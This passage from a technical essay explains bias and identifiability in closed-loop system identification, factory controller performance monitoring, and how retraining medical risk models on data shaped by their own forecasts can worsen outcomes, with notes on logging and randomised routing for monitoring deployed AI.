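Φ_u is the action's power at that frequency, or how much of its variance comes from swings of that speed. Φ_fb is the part of that power due to feedback. H₀ describes how a shock actually spreads over time, and H describes how the fitted noise model assumes it spreads.

The factors multiply, so the bias is small if any one of them is small. The noise-to-input ratio σₐ²/Φ_u is small when the actions are large compared with the shocks. The feedback share Φ_fb/Φ_u is small when most of the variation in the actions comes from something other than the outcome. The last factor is zero if the noise model is right, however strong the feedback. Independent variation in the actions reduces both ratios because it raises Φ_u without raising Φ_fb. For a given error in the noise model, B is then inversely proportional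 to the total power of the action, Φ_u.

Operators seldom want to weaken the feedback, because it controls the process. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), which applies these conditions to models of electricity demand, adds that the strength of the feedback can differ a lot between experiments. That leaves the analyst to improve the noise model and the independent variation.

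Enqvist illustrates the noise model's importance with a record of 10,000 samples. A model with the correct form for the plant gave a clearly wrong estimate when its noise model was simplified, but an accurate one when the noise model also had the correct form. An analyst who doesn't know the correct form can use a very flexible model instead, and one with 150 coefficients came close to the correct result in this example.

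The formula assumes a delay in the loop. The static example has none, so the slope would be 0.5 at var(r) = 1 even with a perfect noise model. A coarse log can cause the same problem in a loop that does have a delay. If a hospital stores one row per patient per day, and doctors measure, treat and measure again within that day, the row mixes the doctors' response with the condition that prompted it.

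### Three ways to allow for feedback

The two main alternatives to the direct method both start from the independent signal r. The static example with var(r) = 1 shows how they work.

The indirect method regresses the outcome on r instead of on the action. Since r is independent of the disturbance, this regression is unbiased. Its slope is g/(1 + gK) = 2/3, the effect of r through the whole loop. The analyst then uses the known value K = 1 to recover the effect of the action alone, which is (2/3)/(1 − 2/3) = 2. This works only if the analyst knows the controller exactly. An analyst who believes K is 0.8 would get 1.43, and one who believes it is 1.2 would get 3.33. Enqvist warns that even a limit on the controller's output causes errors of this kind.

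The joint input-output method also measures how r affects the action, which gives a slope of 1/(1 + gK) = 1/3. Dividing the first slope by the second gives (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 without using K. Statisticians call a variable used this way an instrument.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Actions, outcomes and a good noise model | The noise model is wrong, or the actions hardly vary except through feedback |
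| Indirect | The independent signal, outcomes and the exact controller | The controller does not behave as described |
| Joint input-output | Usually the independent signal, actions and outcomes | The signal hardly moves the actions, or the process is strongly nonlinear |

Sources disagree about which method is most precise. Enqvist says the indirect and joint methods typically have a higher variance than the direct one. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, found the same variance for the direct method and several indirect ones, including a version of the joint method. Their result applies in the limit of very long records and very flexible models, where they say some differences between the methods apparently don't show up. They add that the direct method reaches this variance only if its noise model is right, whereas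 the indirect methods can use a wrong one. An operator who knows little about the disturbances therefore has a good reason to record r.

### When the record cannot settle the question

Bias makes an estimate wrong, but a record can also be insufficient to determine the right answer when several different plants would have produced exactly the same data. Engineers call a plant identifiable if a long enough record would distinguish it from the alternatives.

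Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, gives a simple case. Suppose that a fraction p of each deviation carries over to the next period:

yₜ = pyₜ₋₁ + guₜ₋₁ + aₜ

and the controller always applies uₜ = −Kyₜ. Substituting the controller's rule gives

yₜ = (p − gK)yₜ₋₁ + aₜ

The record determines only the combination p − gK. This equals 0.4 when p = 0.9, g = 0.5 and K = 1, but also when p = 0.4 and g = 0. The two processes therefore fit every record equally well, even though deviations in the first are persistent and the controller strongly counteracts them, while deviations in the second fade by themselves and the controller has no effect.

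Suppose the combination later rises from 0.4 to 0.45. Disturbances may have become more persistent (p = 0.95), or the actions may have become weaker (g = 0.45). The operator can see that something changed but can't tell which of these happened. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) use the same example in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* and note that knowing K does not help. The operator could work out g if p were also known.

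An operator can also get the answer by using two settings of the controller. If K is 1 for part of the record and 0.5 for the rest, the record gives two equations:

p − g = 0.4

p − 0.5g = 0.65

Their only solution is p = 0.9 and g = 0.5. In general, according to Gustavsson and colleagues, an operator who relies on switching alone needs at least 1 + (number of actions)/(number of outcomes) different settings. Two settings are enough when there are as many outcomes as actions. A system with six separate actions and a single score would need at least seven.

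The more general remedy is to add excitation to the actions. Gustavsson and colleagues proved that a linear process is identifiable under any feedback if each action gets its own sufficiently varied independent signal, the loop contains a delay, and the model is flexible enough. Excitation also provides the r that the indirect and joint methods need.

A record may be informative without excitation or switching if the controller's rule is complicated enough or the delay is long enough. But to check this, the operator must know how complex the true process is. Gustavsson and colleagues warn that the operator cannot work that out from the data afterwards, because a family of other processes would have produced the same record. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model is right, and the operator has to secure identifiability before collecting the data.

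### How much excitation is enough

Gevers and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the estimated plant at one frequency:

var(Ĝ) ≈ (n/N) × Φ_v/Φ_r

Here n is the number of coefficients that describe the plant's dynamics, N is the number of samples, Φ_v is the power of the disturbance, and Φ_r is the part of the action's power that comes from the independent signal. The formula does not include the power that comes from feedback, so an analyst may learn very little about the plant even when the controller acts vigorously.

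In the static example, the standard error of the joint method's estimate is about

(1 + gK) × sd(v) / (sd(r) × √N)

where sd means standard deviation. With g = 2, K = 1 and equal standard deviations of 1, about 900 observations give a standard error of 0.1. If the test signal is a tenth as large, the operator needs about 90,000.

A stronger controller makes this worse because it suppresses the test signal along with the disturbances. Raising K from 1 to 4 increases the 900 observations to 8,100. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, derive that, in general, estimates are least accurate at the frequencies where control is best. They also warn that methods of this kind divide by an estimated quantity that may be close to zero, so single estimates can be very inaccurate.

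This does not mean that an operator should weaken the controller in order to learn. Excitation disturbs production, so a fair comparison of experiments with and without feedback holds the total variation of the output fixed. Gustavsson and colleagues found that under this condition, experiments without feedback are not necessarily better, and in one of their examples they are almost always worse. Their rule of thumb is to use feedback to reduce the output's variance as far as possible, then add a test signal until the variance reaches the highest acceptable level.

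*Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh, 2026) makes this approach more practical. Its method uses a recorded test signal as an instrument and works without knowledge of the controller, which may be nonlinear. The controller must respond only to past outcomes, the loop must be stable, and the plant must be linear, although it may be unstable without control. The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, but how soon it is small enough depends on the controller, because a stable loop can still give a weak instrument.

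### Nonlinear processes

Most of this theory relies on superposition, which means that in a linear loop the effects of the test signal and the noise add, so an analyst can separate them. This fails in a nonlinear loop because the effect of each depends on the size of the other.

*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) extends the indirect method to such loops, using neural networks as plant models. Feeding the network the test signal instead of the recorded action removes the main source of correlation with the noise. The remaining bias depends on the square of the noise and on the curvature of the process and the controller. It is small when the noise is small, but unlike in the linear case, it does not vanish as the record grows.

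A test of the method used a simulated robot that moves against drag while a controller pulls it towards a target. The score is 100 for a perfect forecast of the robot's path and 0 for a forecast no better than predicting the path's average. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.1 to 2, the direct method's score fell from 82.9 to −7.0 and the indirect method's from 86.7 to 60.9. The direct models' errors were correlated with the noise, so the networks had learned some of the noise as if it were part of the robot's motion.

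Their result with no noise but a weak test signal matters more for monitoring. The direct model still passed a test in which the controller was running, but it scored −28 when the researchers fed it actions without the controller. A model of the environment can therefore forecast well while the deployed system behaves as usual, yet be badly wrong about what would happen if the system changed. Landau and colleagues make the related point that the validation of a model identified in closed loop depends on the controller.

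The method requires an exact copy of the controller, and its stability guarantee holds only if a small change in the controller's input never causes a disproportionately large change in its output. All the tests were simulations with one or two action signals.

### What carries over to logged AI data

The basic bias also applies to AI logs, because it can arise when actions respond to something that also affects the outcome. If a service sends difficult requests to a larger model and easy ones to a smaller model, its logs may show that the larger model fails more often. If a coding agent makes more attempts at harder tasks, its logs may show that extra attempts go with worse results. An operator who acted on these figures would retire the better model or limit the attempts that were helping.

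Monitoring deployed AI also needs independent variation. An operator can create it by occasionally routing a request at random and recording which requests those were, so that the random routing serves as an instrument. The theory implies that the log should include the action taken, the random part of the choice, and the order of events. A test signal is weak if people ignore it. If doctors follow a randomly added alert one time in ten, the alert hardly changes treatment, and the hospital needs many more patients to measure the effect.

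Software updates are a poor substitute for deliberately switching controllers, because the two-setting calculation assumes that the process stays the same under both settings. If a provider changes a model once, in March, the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in March, so intrinsic drift can be mistaken for an effect of the update. Alternating between two versions many times over the same weeks largely avoids this problem.

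The indirect method only partly carries over to deployed AI. An operator can often keep an exact copy of the model, which many factory engineers don't have for their controllers. But in a hospital the full controller includes the doctors, and no exact model of them exists. Language models also seem unlikely to meet the smoothness condition of Meroi and colleagues, since a small change in a prompt can produce a completely different answer. The instrument method looks like a better match because it doesn't require knowledge of the controller. But its error guarantee covers linear plants with numerical actions, and an operator would first have to convert an agent's text and code to numbers.

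The assumption of a stable loop may be the hardest to satisfy. In a stable loop, the effects of an action stay bounded and usually fade, so a long record shows the same process repeatedly. But the near-duplicate functions that a coding agent leaves in a repository remain there. The early and late parts of its log then come from different environments, so averaging over the whole log does not give a valid estimate for either one.

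Even without such a buildup, an operator who is monitoring for change can't assume that the process is unchanging. The usual compromise is to re-estimate the effect from each recent window of data. In the static example, a standard error of 0.1 took about 900 observations, so an operator who gets 30 a day needs a month for each estimate. If the action's effect halves mid-month, the estimate will fall between the old and new values, and the operator will have to wait another month for one that uses only data from after the change.

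## Factory records: separating a faulty controller from a changed disturbance

Engineers have used ordinary records to score factory controllers since the 1990s. They can usually find the control loops that perform badly, but the records often don't show why. Bauer, Horch and colleagues (2016) surveyed industrial users for *The current state of control loop performance monitoring* because researchers had published many detection methods and it was unclear which ones worked in industry.

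### A survey of 26,000 controllers

Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* reports grades for 26,000 controllers in industries such as oil refining, chemicals and paper. Both worked for Honeywell, which sold a monitoring service. The survey graded 16% of the controllers as excellent, 16% as acceptable, 22% as fair and 10% as poor. The other 36% were effectively in open loop, meaning they weren't controlling anything for much of the time.

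Software assigned the grades by combining a minimum variance benchmark, like the Harris index, with a measure of oscillation. Honeywell tuned the combination separately for flow, pressure, level and other types of measurement, then adjusted it after feedback from plants. The grades therefore reflect what engineers expect of each type of controller in practice, not a theoretical ideal. The software generally graded controllers with minor deviations as acceptable or excellent, and unacceptably sluggish or oscillating ones as fair or poor. A controller counted as open loop if it was in manual mode, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30% of a 5,000-sample record.

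Only about a third of all the controllers were acceptable or better, as in the older studies that Desborough and Miller cite. Among the 64% that were controlling something, half were acceptable or better. The other 36% were open-loop, which was normal for some of them, such as a controller that regulates a bypass flow only while the plant starts up. Many others were obsolete, or staff could not switch them to automatic because of a problem in the plant.

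The grades also depend on what each controller is for. Many tanks exist to absorb surges, so a good level controller lets the level drift and keeps the outflow steady. The survey's software graded every level controller as if it had this purpose, although Desborough and Miller say only about two thirds do. If level controllers made up a fifth of the sample, as they did in a smaller Honeywell survey, the software graded about 7% of all controllers against the wrong aim.

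This kind of survey can't show causes, because it gives each controller one grade for one stretch of data. Desborough and Miller attribute about a third of the fair and poor grades, or about 11% of all controllers, to valves. In 1998, Honeywell interviewed more than twenty managers, engineers and technicians at eight sites. They reported that many problems came from outside the controller and that retuning solved only a small proportion of them.

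There is less agreement about why the performance of predictive controllers, which plan their actions with a model of the process, declines. Honeywell's customers blamed the way people operated the controllers more often than the model or the tuning. *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection for Cross-directional Processes* attributes most declines to the model, while Kano, Shigi and colleagues, in *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch from Routine Operation Data*, say changes in the process are the usual cause. These are general statements rather than counts of diagnosed faults, and people who develop mismatch detectors may see more mismatch than plant staff do.

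A later summary, the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Controller Performance Monitoring* (2019), reports that 40% of industrial loops perform satisfactorily or better. That is higher than Honeywell's 32%, but it is evidence of improvement only if both figures come from the same grading method.

### Three explanations for a rise in variance

Suppose that several signals in a plant start to vary more and stay that way. Dumont and colleagues list three possible causes: larger disturbances, model-plant mismatch and poor tuning. Engineers usually switch some loops to manual control to see whether the signals settle. If they do, the controller was making the variation worse, but the test doesn't show whether its model or its tuning is at fault.

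Re-identifying the whole model and retuning the controller is expensive. Desborough and Miller put the engineering cost at $250 to $1,000 for each pair of one input and one output, not counting disruption to production. A controller with three inputs and seven outputs can have up to 21 pairs. Engineers therefore want to know whether the model is wrong, and if so, which part.

Causes can also combine, as they did at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. In 1998 the refinery upgraded a predictive controller without retesting the process. That year the feed source and the desired product mix also changed, and the reactor temperatures began to oscillate. A consultant updated a small fraction of the controller's models and changed some temperature limits, and a separate assessment found four badly tuned controllers. After the repairs, the refinery could switch on an optimiser that raised throughput.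 Because there were several repairs, the higher throughput doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

### Comparing automatic with manual control

In 2001, Kammer and colleagues developed a test that uses a period of manual control to check the model. Dumont and colleagues describe the test and apply it to a real plant.

The static example from the previous section shows the idea. There, y = gu + v and u = −Ky. Let ĝ be the value that the controller's model gives for the effect g. The model's error is the part of the outcome that it does not explain:

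e = y − ĝu = v × (1 + ĝK)/(1 + gK)

If the model is right, the fraction equals 1 and the error is just the disturbance. Under manual control with the action held constant, the outcome also varies only with the disturbance, so the two records should vary in the same way. If the model assumes an effect of 2 but the action has lost half its strength, so that g = 1, then with K = 1 the error's variance under automatic control is 2.25 times the outcome's variance under manual control.

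The full test compares the two records frequency by frequency. It rejects the model if the records differ by more than chance would explain, typically with a 1% risk of a false alarm. For a controller with many inputs and outputs, it also indicates which part of the model is wrong. The engineer needs the recorded inputs and outputs, the controller's model and a period of manual operation, but not the controller's rule, which vendors often don't disclose. The process must be stable without the controller.

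The most demanding assumption is that the disturbance behaves the same way in both periods. If its variance were 2.25 times as large during automatic control, a correct model would give the same result as the weakened action. A change in the disturbance could also hide a real mismatch. Alternating several times would also help here, but it would cause more disruption.

Dumont and colleagues tried the test on about eight hours of records from an industrial lime kiln, a furnace that produces quicklime. Its controller adjusted the fuel supply and fan speed to regulate the oxygen level and the temperature at the cold end. During the manual period, an operator kept adjusting the fuel and fan to hold both outputs within range, so the outputs reflected the operator's changes as well as the disturbance. The researchers therefore subtracted the model's estimate of the operator's effect from the outputs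 and compared the model's errors in the two periods. This correction relies on the model that the test is supposed to check.

The test did not reject the model for either output. Dumont and colleagues attribute this mainly to the controller's very cautious design. If the controller in the static example is made more cautious, with K = 0.1 instead of 1, halving the action's strength raises the ratio of variances to only 1.19, which would be hard to detect in a short record. The result means that any mismatch had little effect on this controller, not that the model was accurate. A more aggressive controller with the same model might have failed the test.

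A hospital could run a similar comparison by hiding a model's forecasts from doctors for a while. But if the doctors mostly ignored the forecasts, the two periods would look alike whether or not the model was right.

### Finding the part of a model that is wrong

If one part of a controller's model is wrong, the model's error should correlate with the input that part describes. But feedback biases simple correlations, and the inputs move together because the controller calculates them all from the same measurements.

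Badwe, Shah and colleagues deal with both problems in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*. They choose a period in which the targets changed often and estimate how each input responded to those changes. They keep only that part of the input, which is independent of the disturbance. They then take this part and the model's error, remove from each whatever the other inputs can explain, and correlate what is left. The target changes serve the same purpose as the independent signal r in the previous section.

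They tested the method on 1,440 samples from a simulated process with three inputs and three outputs. The controller's model understated the effect of input 1 on outputs 1 and 2 by half but was otherwise correct.

| Correlation with the model's error for | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, ordinary | −0.63 | 0.29 | −0.88 |
| Output 1, partial | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Output 2, ordinary | −0.62 | 0.28 | −0.87 |
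| Output 2, partial | 0.40 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

An engineer who used ordinary correlations would have started by repairing the model for input 3, even though that model was correct. The partial correlations point to the model for input 1.

Badwe and colleagues also applied the method to a kerosene unit at Suncor Energy's oil-sands plant in Alberta, where a predictive controller's performance had deteriorated since late 2006. Using 2,000 data points, the method singled out two parts of the model, one describing how the reboiler temperature affects a pressure valve and the other how the reflux flow affects a level valve. A separate analysis re-estimated the whole model and found large errors in the same two places, including effects with the wrong sign. The researchers attribute this to changes in the unit's operation since the controller was installed two years earlier. This test on plant data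 is stronger evidence than a simulation, but both analyses used the same records, and neither shows whether correcting the model would have restored performance.

The method fails if the targets never change, because the correlations then reflect only the controller's own rule, as in the previous section. Badwe and colleagues expect this to be rare, because in many plants an optimiser keeps recalculating the targets. They intend the method for engineers who have already confirmed that mismatch is causing the trouble. It shows where the model is wrong, but part of the model can be badly wrong without affecting performance much.

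Kano and colleagues argue that routine data contain too little independent variation to estimate the mismatch itself. Their method uses a statistical test to select the past inputs that help explain the model's error. It repeats the selection with increasing amounts of artificial noise added to the error, so that only inputs strongly linked to the error remain. In a simulated distillation column, the model understated one effect by 50% and another by 20%, with errors of about 5% or less elsewhere. The two large errors scored 5.15 and 0.93, and no other part of the model scored above 0.03. But the simulated "routine" data included step changes in the targets and the feed, so this result doesn't show that the method works on a plant without such changes.

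### Tracking the plant and the disturbance separately

None of these methods keeps a running record of the disturbance. In *Support Vector Machine Approach for Model-Plant Mismatch Detection*, Lu, Forbes and colleagues repeatedly estimate a plant model and a disturbance model from routine data and set a separate alarm on each.

For each window of data, the method first fits a very flexible model of how shocks spread over time. It uses this model to filter the records so that the remaining noise is unpredictable, then fits the plant model to the filtered records. This avoids the bias that a wrong noise model would cause. The plant estimate provably approaches the true value as the record grows, provided that the records are informative enough. The method doesn't need knowledge of the controller or a test signal, but it does need an approximate value for the delay and a controller complicated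 enough to make the plant identifiable. Predictive controllers are often complicated enough, because they change their behaviour when they reach a limit.

Estimates from routine data vary a lot even when nothing has changed. Lu and colleagues therefore collect estimates from a period of good performance and train a one-class support vector machine on them. It learns a boundary around normal examples and flags anything outside, so it needs no examples of faults. They train one classifier for the plant and another for the disturbance.

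Their main test simulated 15 hours of a paper machine whose controller adjusts the flow of pulp to keep the paper's weight constant. The targets never changed. After 7 hours the researchers changed the disturbance from one that tended to reverse from one sample to the next to one that tended to persist. Its variance stayed the same, so a check of only the disturbance's size would have missed the change. After 11 hours they doubled the plant's response to the controller.

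The classifiers trained on the first 3 hours and then tested a two-hour window every 5 minutes. The disturbance classifier began to flag windows after the change at 7 hours, but the plant alarm sounded only after the researchers doubled the response. A second simulation, with three inputs and three outputs, ran for almost 29 hours and included one disturbance change and two doubled responses. The method flagged the parts of the model that had changed and no others, although the changes barely showed in the variance of the records.

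Operators want this separation, but the evidence for it is two simulated runs with large changes, which are too few to give a false-alarm rate or an average detection delay. The training set for the first run was also small, because three hours of data contain only 13 two-hour windows spaced 5 minutes apart, and these overlap heavily. Lu and colleagues enlarged the set by drawing random values around the estimates, with a spread the user must choose. The plant alarm sounds only when more than 95% of the windows from the last two hours look abnormal, so it comes roughly two hours after the first abnormal window.

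Lu and colleagues warn that the method may fail if the controller is too simple or the delay too short. If the plant responds only weakly to the controller, the estimates are so uncertain that they can hide a real change. Paper machines also switch grades of paper about once a day, and the classifiers need new training data after each switch.

*Model-Plant Mismatch Detection for Cross-directional Processes*, from the same research group, extends the method to controllers that work across the width of the sheet. It argues that even a wrong delay value is acceptable, because the method detects changes from the training period rather than identifying the true plant. This is a fair answer on missed changes but less convincing on false alarms, since a biased estimate can move when only the disturbance has changed, as the regression slope did in the previous section.

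If the plant and the disturbance both look unchanged, the controller's tuning is the remaining explanation, provided the engineer can also rule out problems with the valves and the data.

### Faulty valves and altered data

A sticking valve ignores small changes in the controller's signal, then jumps to a new position when the signal has moved far enough. As *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment (CORAL)* (2026) explains, both the signal and the output then oscillate, but plants rarely measure the valve's actual position. Engineers have to infer the fault from the same two signals they use to judge the controller.

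Alexander Horch proposed a simple test for whether a valve or the controller's tuning is causing an oscillation, based on the correlation between the controller's signal and the output at the same moment. The correlation should be close to zero if the valve is the cause, and at a peak or trough compared with other time lags if the tuning is. Desborough and Miller applied the test to four confirmed valve faults. It was right about one, inconclusive for two, and failed on the fourth, where the valve stuck only intermittently.

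Inspecting a valve directly can be less reliable than judging it from operating data. At a refinery in Durban, technicians tested the valves of seven badly performing loops, and all seven exceeded the usual limit for sticking and play. Later repairs showed that only three of the loops had a valve problem that affected performance. An expert who looked at plots of normal operation had judged all seven correctly. The sample is small, but it shows that a component can fail its specification without causing the poor performance.

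Records of what people did to the plant can help. Desborough and Miller give an example in which an environmental team tightened leaking valves, and weeks later the operator complained that the loops were sluggish and oscillating. An engineer then had a technician loosen the valves again. The control signals alone would suggest a worn valve, but a maintenance log would show the conflict between the two teams.

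The recorded data can also be inaccurate. In the earlier archiving example, storage alone raised a loop's measured variance from 32.15 to 53.85. The thresholds were 2% for a change worth recording and 4% for a departure from a straight line. Such an archive may also sample the plant less often than the controller acts, which can make fast swings look like slow ones in the records.

This affects the diagnostic methods as well as the simple variance, because those methods depend on how a shock spreads from one sample to the next. If a plant changed its archive settings between the automatic and manual periods of the Kammer test, a correct model could fail the test. Using the same settings for both periods helps, but a fixed threshold may still distort a record more when it varies less. Dumont and colleagues therefore ask for raw data at a suitable sampling rate. The same advice applies to AI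 operators who keep only samples or summaries of their logs.

### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Recent work has produced new alarms, but it has tested diagnosis mostly in simulations. *Automated PID Performance Monitoring for CERN Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes one real deployment, at the physics laboratory CERN. The software collects data from the laboratory's cooling and ventilation controllers, calculates performance measures and displays them on dashboards. It is meant to give early warning of controllers that behave unexpectedly, not to find the cause.

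*Performance-Based Plant-Model-Mismatch Detection in Soft-Sensor Control Loops* (Zhai and Shardt, 2024) studies a case that is closer to deployed AI. A soft sensor is a model that estimates something a plant can't measure quickly, and the controller acts on that estimate. The paper's method raises an alarm when the model's errors become large relative to changes in the target. It works only if the target varies enough. In a simulated reactor, the alarm came about 800 seconds after a mismatch began. Adding a separate disturbance made the alarm come about 100 seconds earlier, so the timing of an alarm about the model depends partly on the disturbance.

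Good control can also hide a change. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) simulates a standard test plant under normal operation, after the loss of a feed, and after a change in cooling-water temperature. The controllers compensate for the temperature change by moving a valve, and the plant's dynamics stay the same. The loss of feed changes how the plant responds, but the controllers may still hold selected variables near their targets, so someone watching only those variables could miss the change. The researchers deliberately disturb one of the controllers to estimate the plant's response.

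Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, respond to an alarm without first diagnosing its cause. Their simulated controller supplies hot water to a district heating network. They point out that its running cost has no fixed standard because it depends on demand and other conditions. They therefore combine eight measures, including the average and variance of efficiency, cost and demand, into a single distance from 35 days of acceptable operation. If the distance stays above a limit for three days, the controller adjusts its own settings. If that doesn't help, it gets a new model of the network.

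The alarm sounded in all three test cases. In one, the water entered the network a degree cooler than the controller had requested. In the other two, demand moved outside the range in the model's training data, slightly in one and far in the other. Adjusting the settings restored acceptable performance after the temperature fault and the small shift in demand, but the large shift required a new model. Knowing which remedy worked was therefore not enough to identify the cause. After the temperature fault, the controller had learned to compensate for the cooler water, and the score returned to normal although the fault remained.

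## Simulations: retraining and monitoring a medical risk model that changes care

Operators often respond to an alarm by retraining the model on recent data. This can work when the environment has drifted on its own, as with the heating controller that needed a new model after a large shift in demand. But a hospital that retrains a risk model uses records of patients whom doctors treated because of the old model's forecasts, so the new model learns from the results of that treatment. Hospitals can't easily test retraining on real patients, and most of the evidence comes from theory and simulation.

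Suppose that in the hospital example, where treatment halves a 40% risk, doctors treat any patient whose forecast is 30% or more. They treat all 1,000 patients, and the hospital records 200 events. After retraining, the model forecasts 20%, so doctors stop treating these patients and 400 events follow. The next retraining returns the forecast to 40%, treatment resumes, and the cycle repeats. The hospital averages 300 events per period, but would have had 200 if it had kept the original model.

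### Forecasts that chase their own effect

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this cycle, which they call naive updating. They compare it to concluding that influenza vaccination is no longer necessary because a successful vaccination programme has made the risk of influenza look low.

In their analysis, each period brings new patients from the same population, and the retrained model learns exactly the event rate that followed the previous model's forecasts. If h(ρ) is the event rate when doctors see a forecast ρ, and e counts the periods, then

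ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ)

A higher forecast prompts more treatment, which lowers the event rate, so h slopes downwards and exactly one forecast equals the event rate it leads to. Whether retraining reaches that forecast depends on how strongly doctors respond. If raising the forecast by one point always lowers the event rate by less than one point, the forecasts swing around this value and settle on it. If it lowers the event rate by more than one point near this value, the forecasts end up alternating between two values, as they do with the abrupt 30% threshold.

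For a gentler response, suppose that h(ρ) = 0.4 − 0.5ρ. A forecast of 40% still halves the risk, and a forecast of zero leaves it at 40%. Repeated retraining moves the forecast from 40% to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and it eventually settles at 26.7%. The forecast then matches the event rate, so a dashboard would show a perfectly calibrated model that needs no further retraining. But the hospital now has 267 events per 1,000 patients, up from 200 with the original forecast. If the benefit of treatment is proportional to the amount given, the hospital also gives about a third less treatment, so how bad this is depends partly on what treatment costs.

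Liley and colleagues also constructed a case in which each new fitting method is better than the last on untreated patients, yet the deployed model's measured performance gets worse. A hospital could therefore reject an improvement. They describe naive updating as a causal mistake in which the analyst attributes the old model's errors to drift in the underlying system, when the interventions produced them.

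One remedy they suggest is a hold-out group. Another is to keep the old scores and use each new one alongside them. In the hospital example, doctors would keep treating patients on the original 40% forecast and use the new 20% forecast only to decide on further treatment. The 40% would still mean the risk before the first treatment, and the 20% would mean the risk after it. But the interventions accumulate with every update, their cost has no upper limit, and in some simulated cases the forecasts became chaotic.

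### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide general terms for these outcomes. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for the error that model θ makes on case Z, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results from deploying θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

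A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data from D(θ), so retraining returns the same model. An operator can check stability by comparing all the candidates on the data that the deployed model produced. Checking optimality requires judging each candidate on the data it would itself produce, and ordinary records contain those data only for models that have run.

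The table applies these definitions to the gentler hospital response, with the squared difference between forecast and outcome as the loss.

| Model | Forecast | Event rate that follows | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% | 0.200 |
| Optimal | 32.5% | 23.75% | 0.189 |
| Stable | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0.196 |

The optimal model forecasts too many events, but its forecasts prompt more treatment than the stable model's, which makes events rarer and easier to predict. If the hospital retrained it on the resulting records, its forecast would become 23.75%, reducing the validation loss on those records to 0.181. Once deployed, that forecast would lead to less treatment, raising the event rate to 28.1% and the loss to 0.204, which is higher than before retraining.

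The optimal model isn't the best one for patients either, since the original forecast leads to fewer events. Performative risk depends on the chosen loss, which here measures forecasting error. A hospital that wants fewer events within a budget has to include both events and costs in its objective, as Liley and colleagues do.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the model. They also showed that, under similar conditions, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one has an upper bound, which shrinks as ε does.

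*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that the distance can be too large for that result to guarantee anything. In the paper's example, the only stable model is the worst possible one. A numerical version has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1. Deploying θ produces the data value z = 0.8θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. The performative risk is then −0.3θ², so the best models are at 1 and −1 and the worst is at 0. An operator who starts at θ = 1 sees z = 0.8. On those data, θ = 0.8 has a slightly lower loss than θ = 1 (−0.32 instead of −0.30), but after deployment its loss is −0.19. Each further retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so the operator moves towards the worst model even though every step looks like an improvement on the current data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, states that stability and optimality are unrelated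 in the general case.

This theory assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. This assumption excludes intrinsic drift, so the theory can explain what retraining does in a feedback loop, but it doesn't help an operator tell which kind of drift has occurred.

### When false alarms come true

Retraining can also reinforce a self-fulfilling loop. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated such a loop using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in the patient's death. In the simulation, when the model wrongly predicted death, doctors gave palliative care and the patient died, so the researchers changed that patient's recorded outcome to death. They then updated the model on the altered records and tested it on separate patients whose outcomes were unaltered.

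At the start, the model wrongly flagged 20% of the patients who survived. After each update, the researchers reset the alarm threshold to keep this false positive rate at 20% on the accumulated records. But those records now counted some false alarms as correct, and the rate kept rising on the untouched test patients. AUC, a common performance measure, stayed stable, so a team that tracked only AUC would have missed the decline. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one who survives. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the altered records changed the ranking very little while moving more survivors past the threshold.

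The researchers also ran the simulation in calendar order, so the data contained real drift as well as the simulated loop. Without the loop, a regularly updated model clearly outperformed one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated, but the old model did better once the loop was included. Earlier research had recommended retraining on only the past year's data, because this adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. In the loop, this was one of the worst methods, which shows that a good remedy for intrinsic drift can make performative drift worse.

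Simulated doctors who followed the model only some of the time slowed the damage. The researchers also made the doctors trust the model less as its false positive rate on the original training patients rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another. In the second type, the alarm threshold rose so much that the model wrongly flagged fewer of the original patients, so the doctors trusted it more as it got worse for new patients.

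Adam and colleagues propose detecting a feedback loop by testing for a change after deployment in the share of recorded deaths that the model had flagged. A new treatment or a different mix of patients could also change that share, so the test alone can't identify the cause.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, examined which design choices limit the damage from updating a deployed model. In most runs, they assumed that the predicted outcome followed every false alarm.

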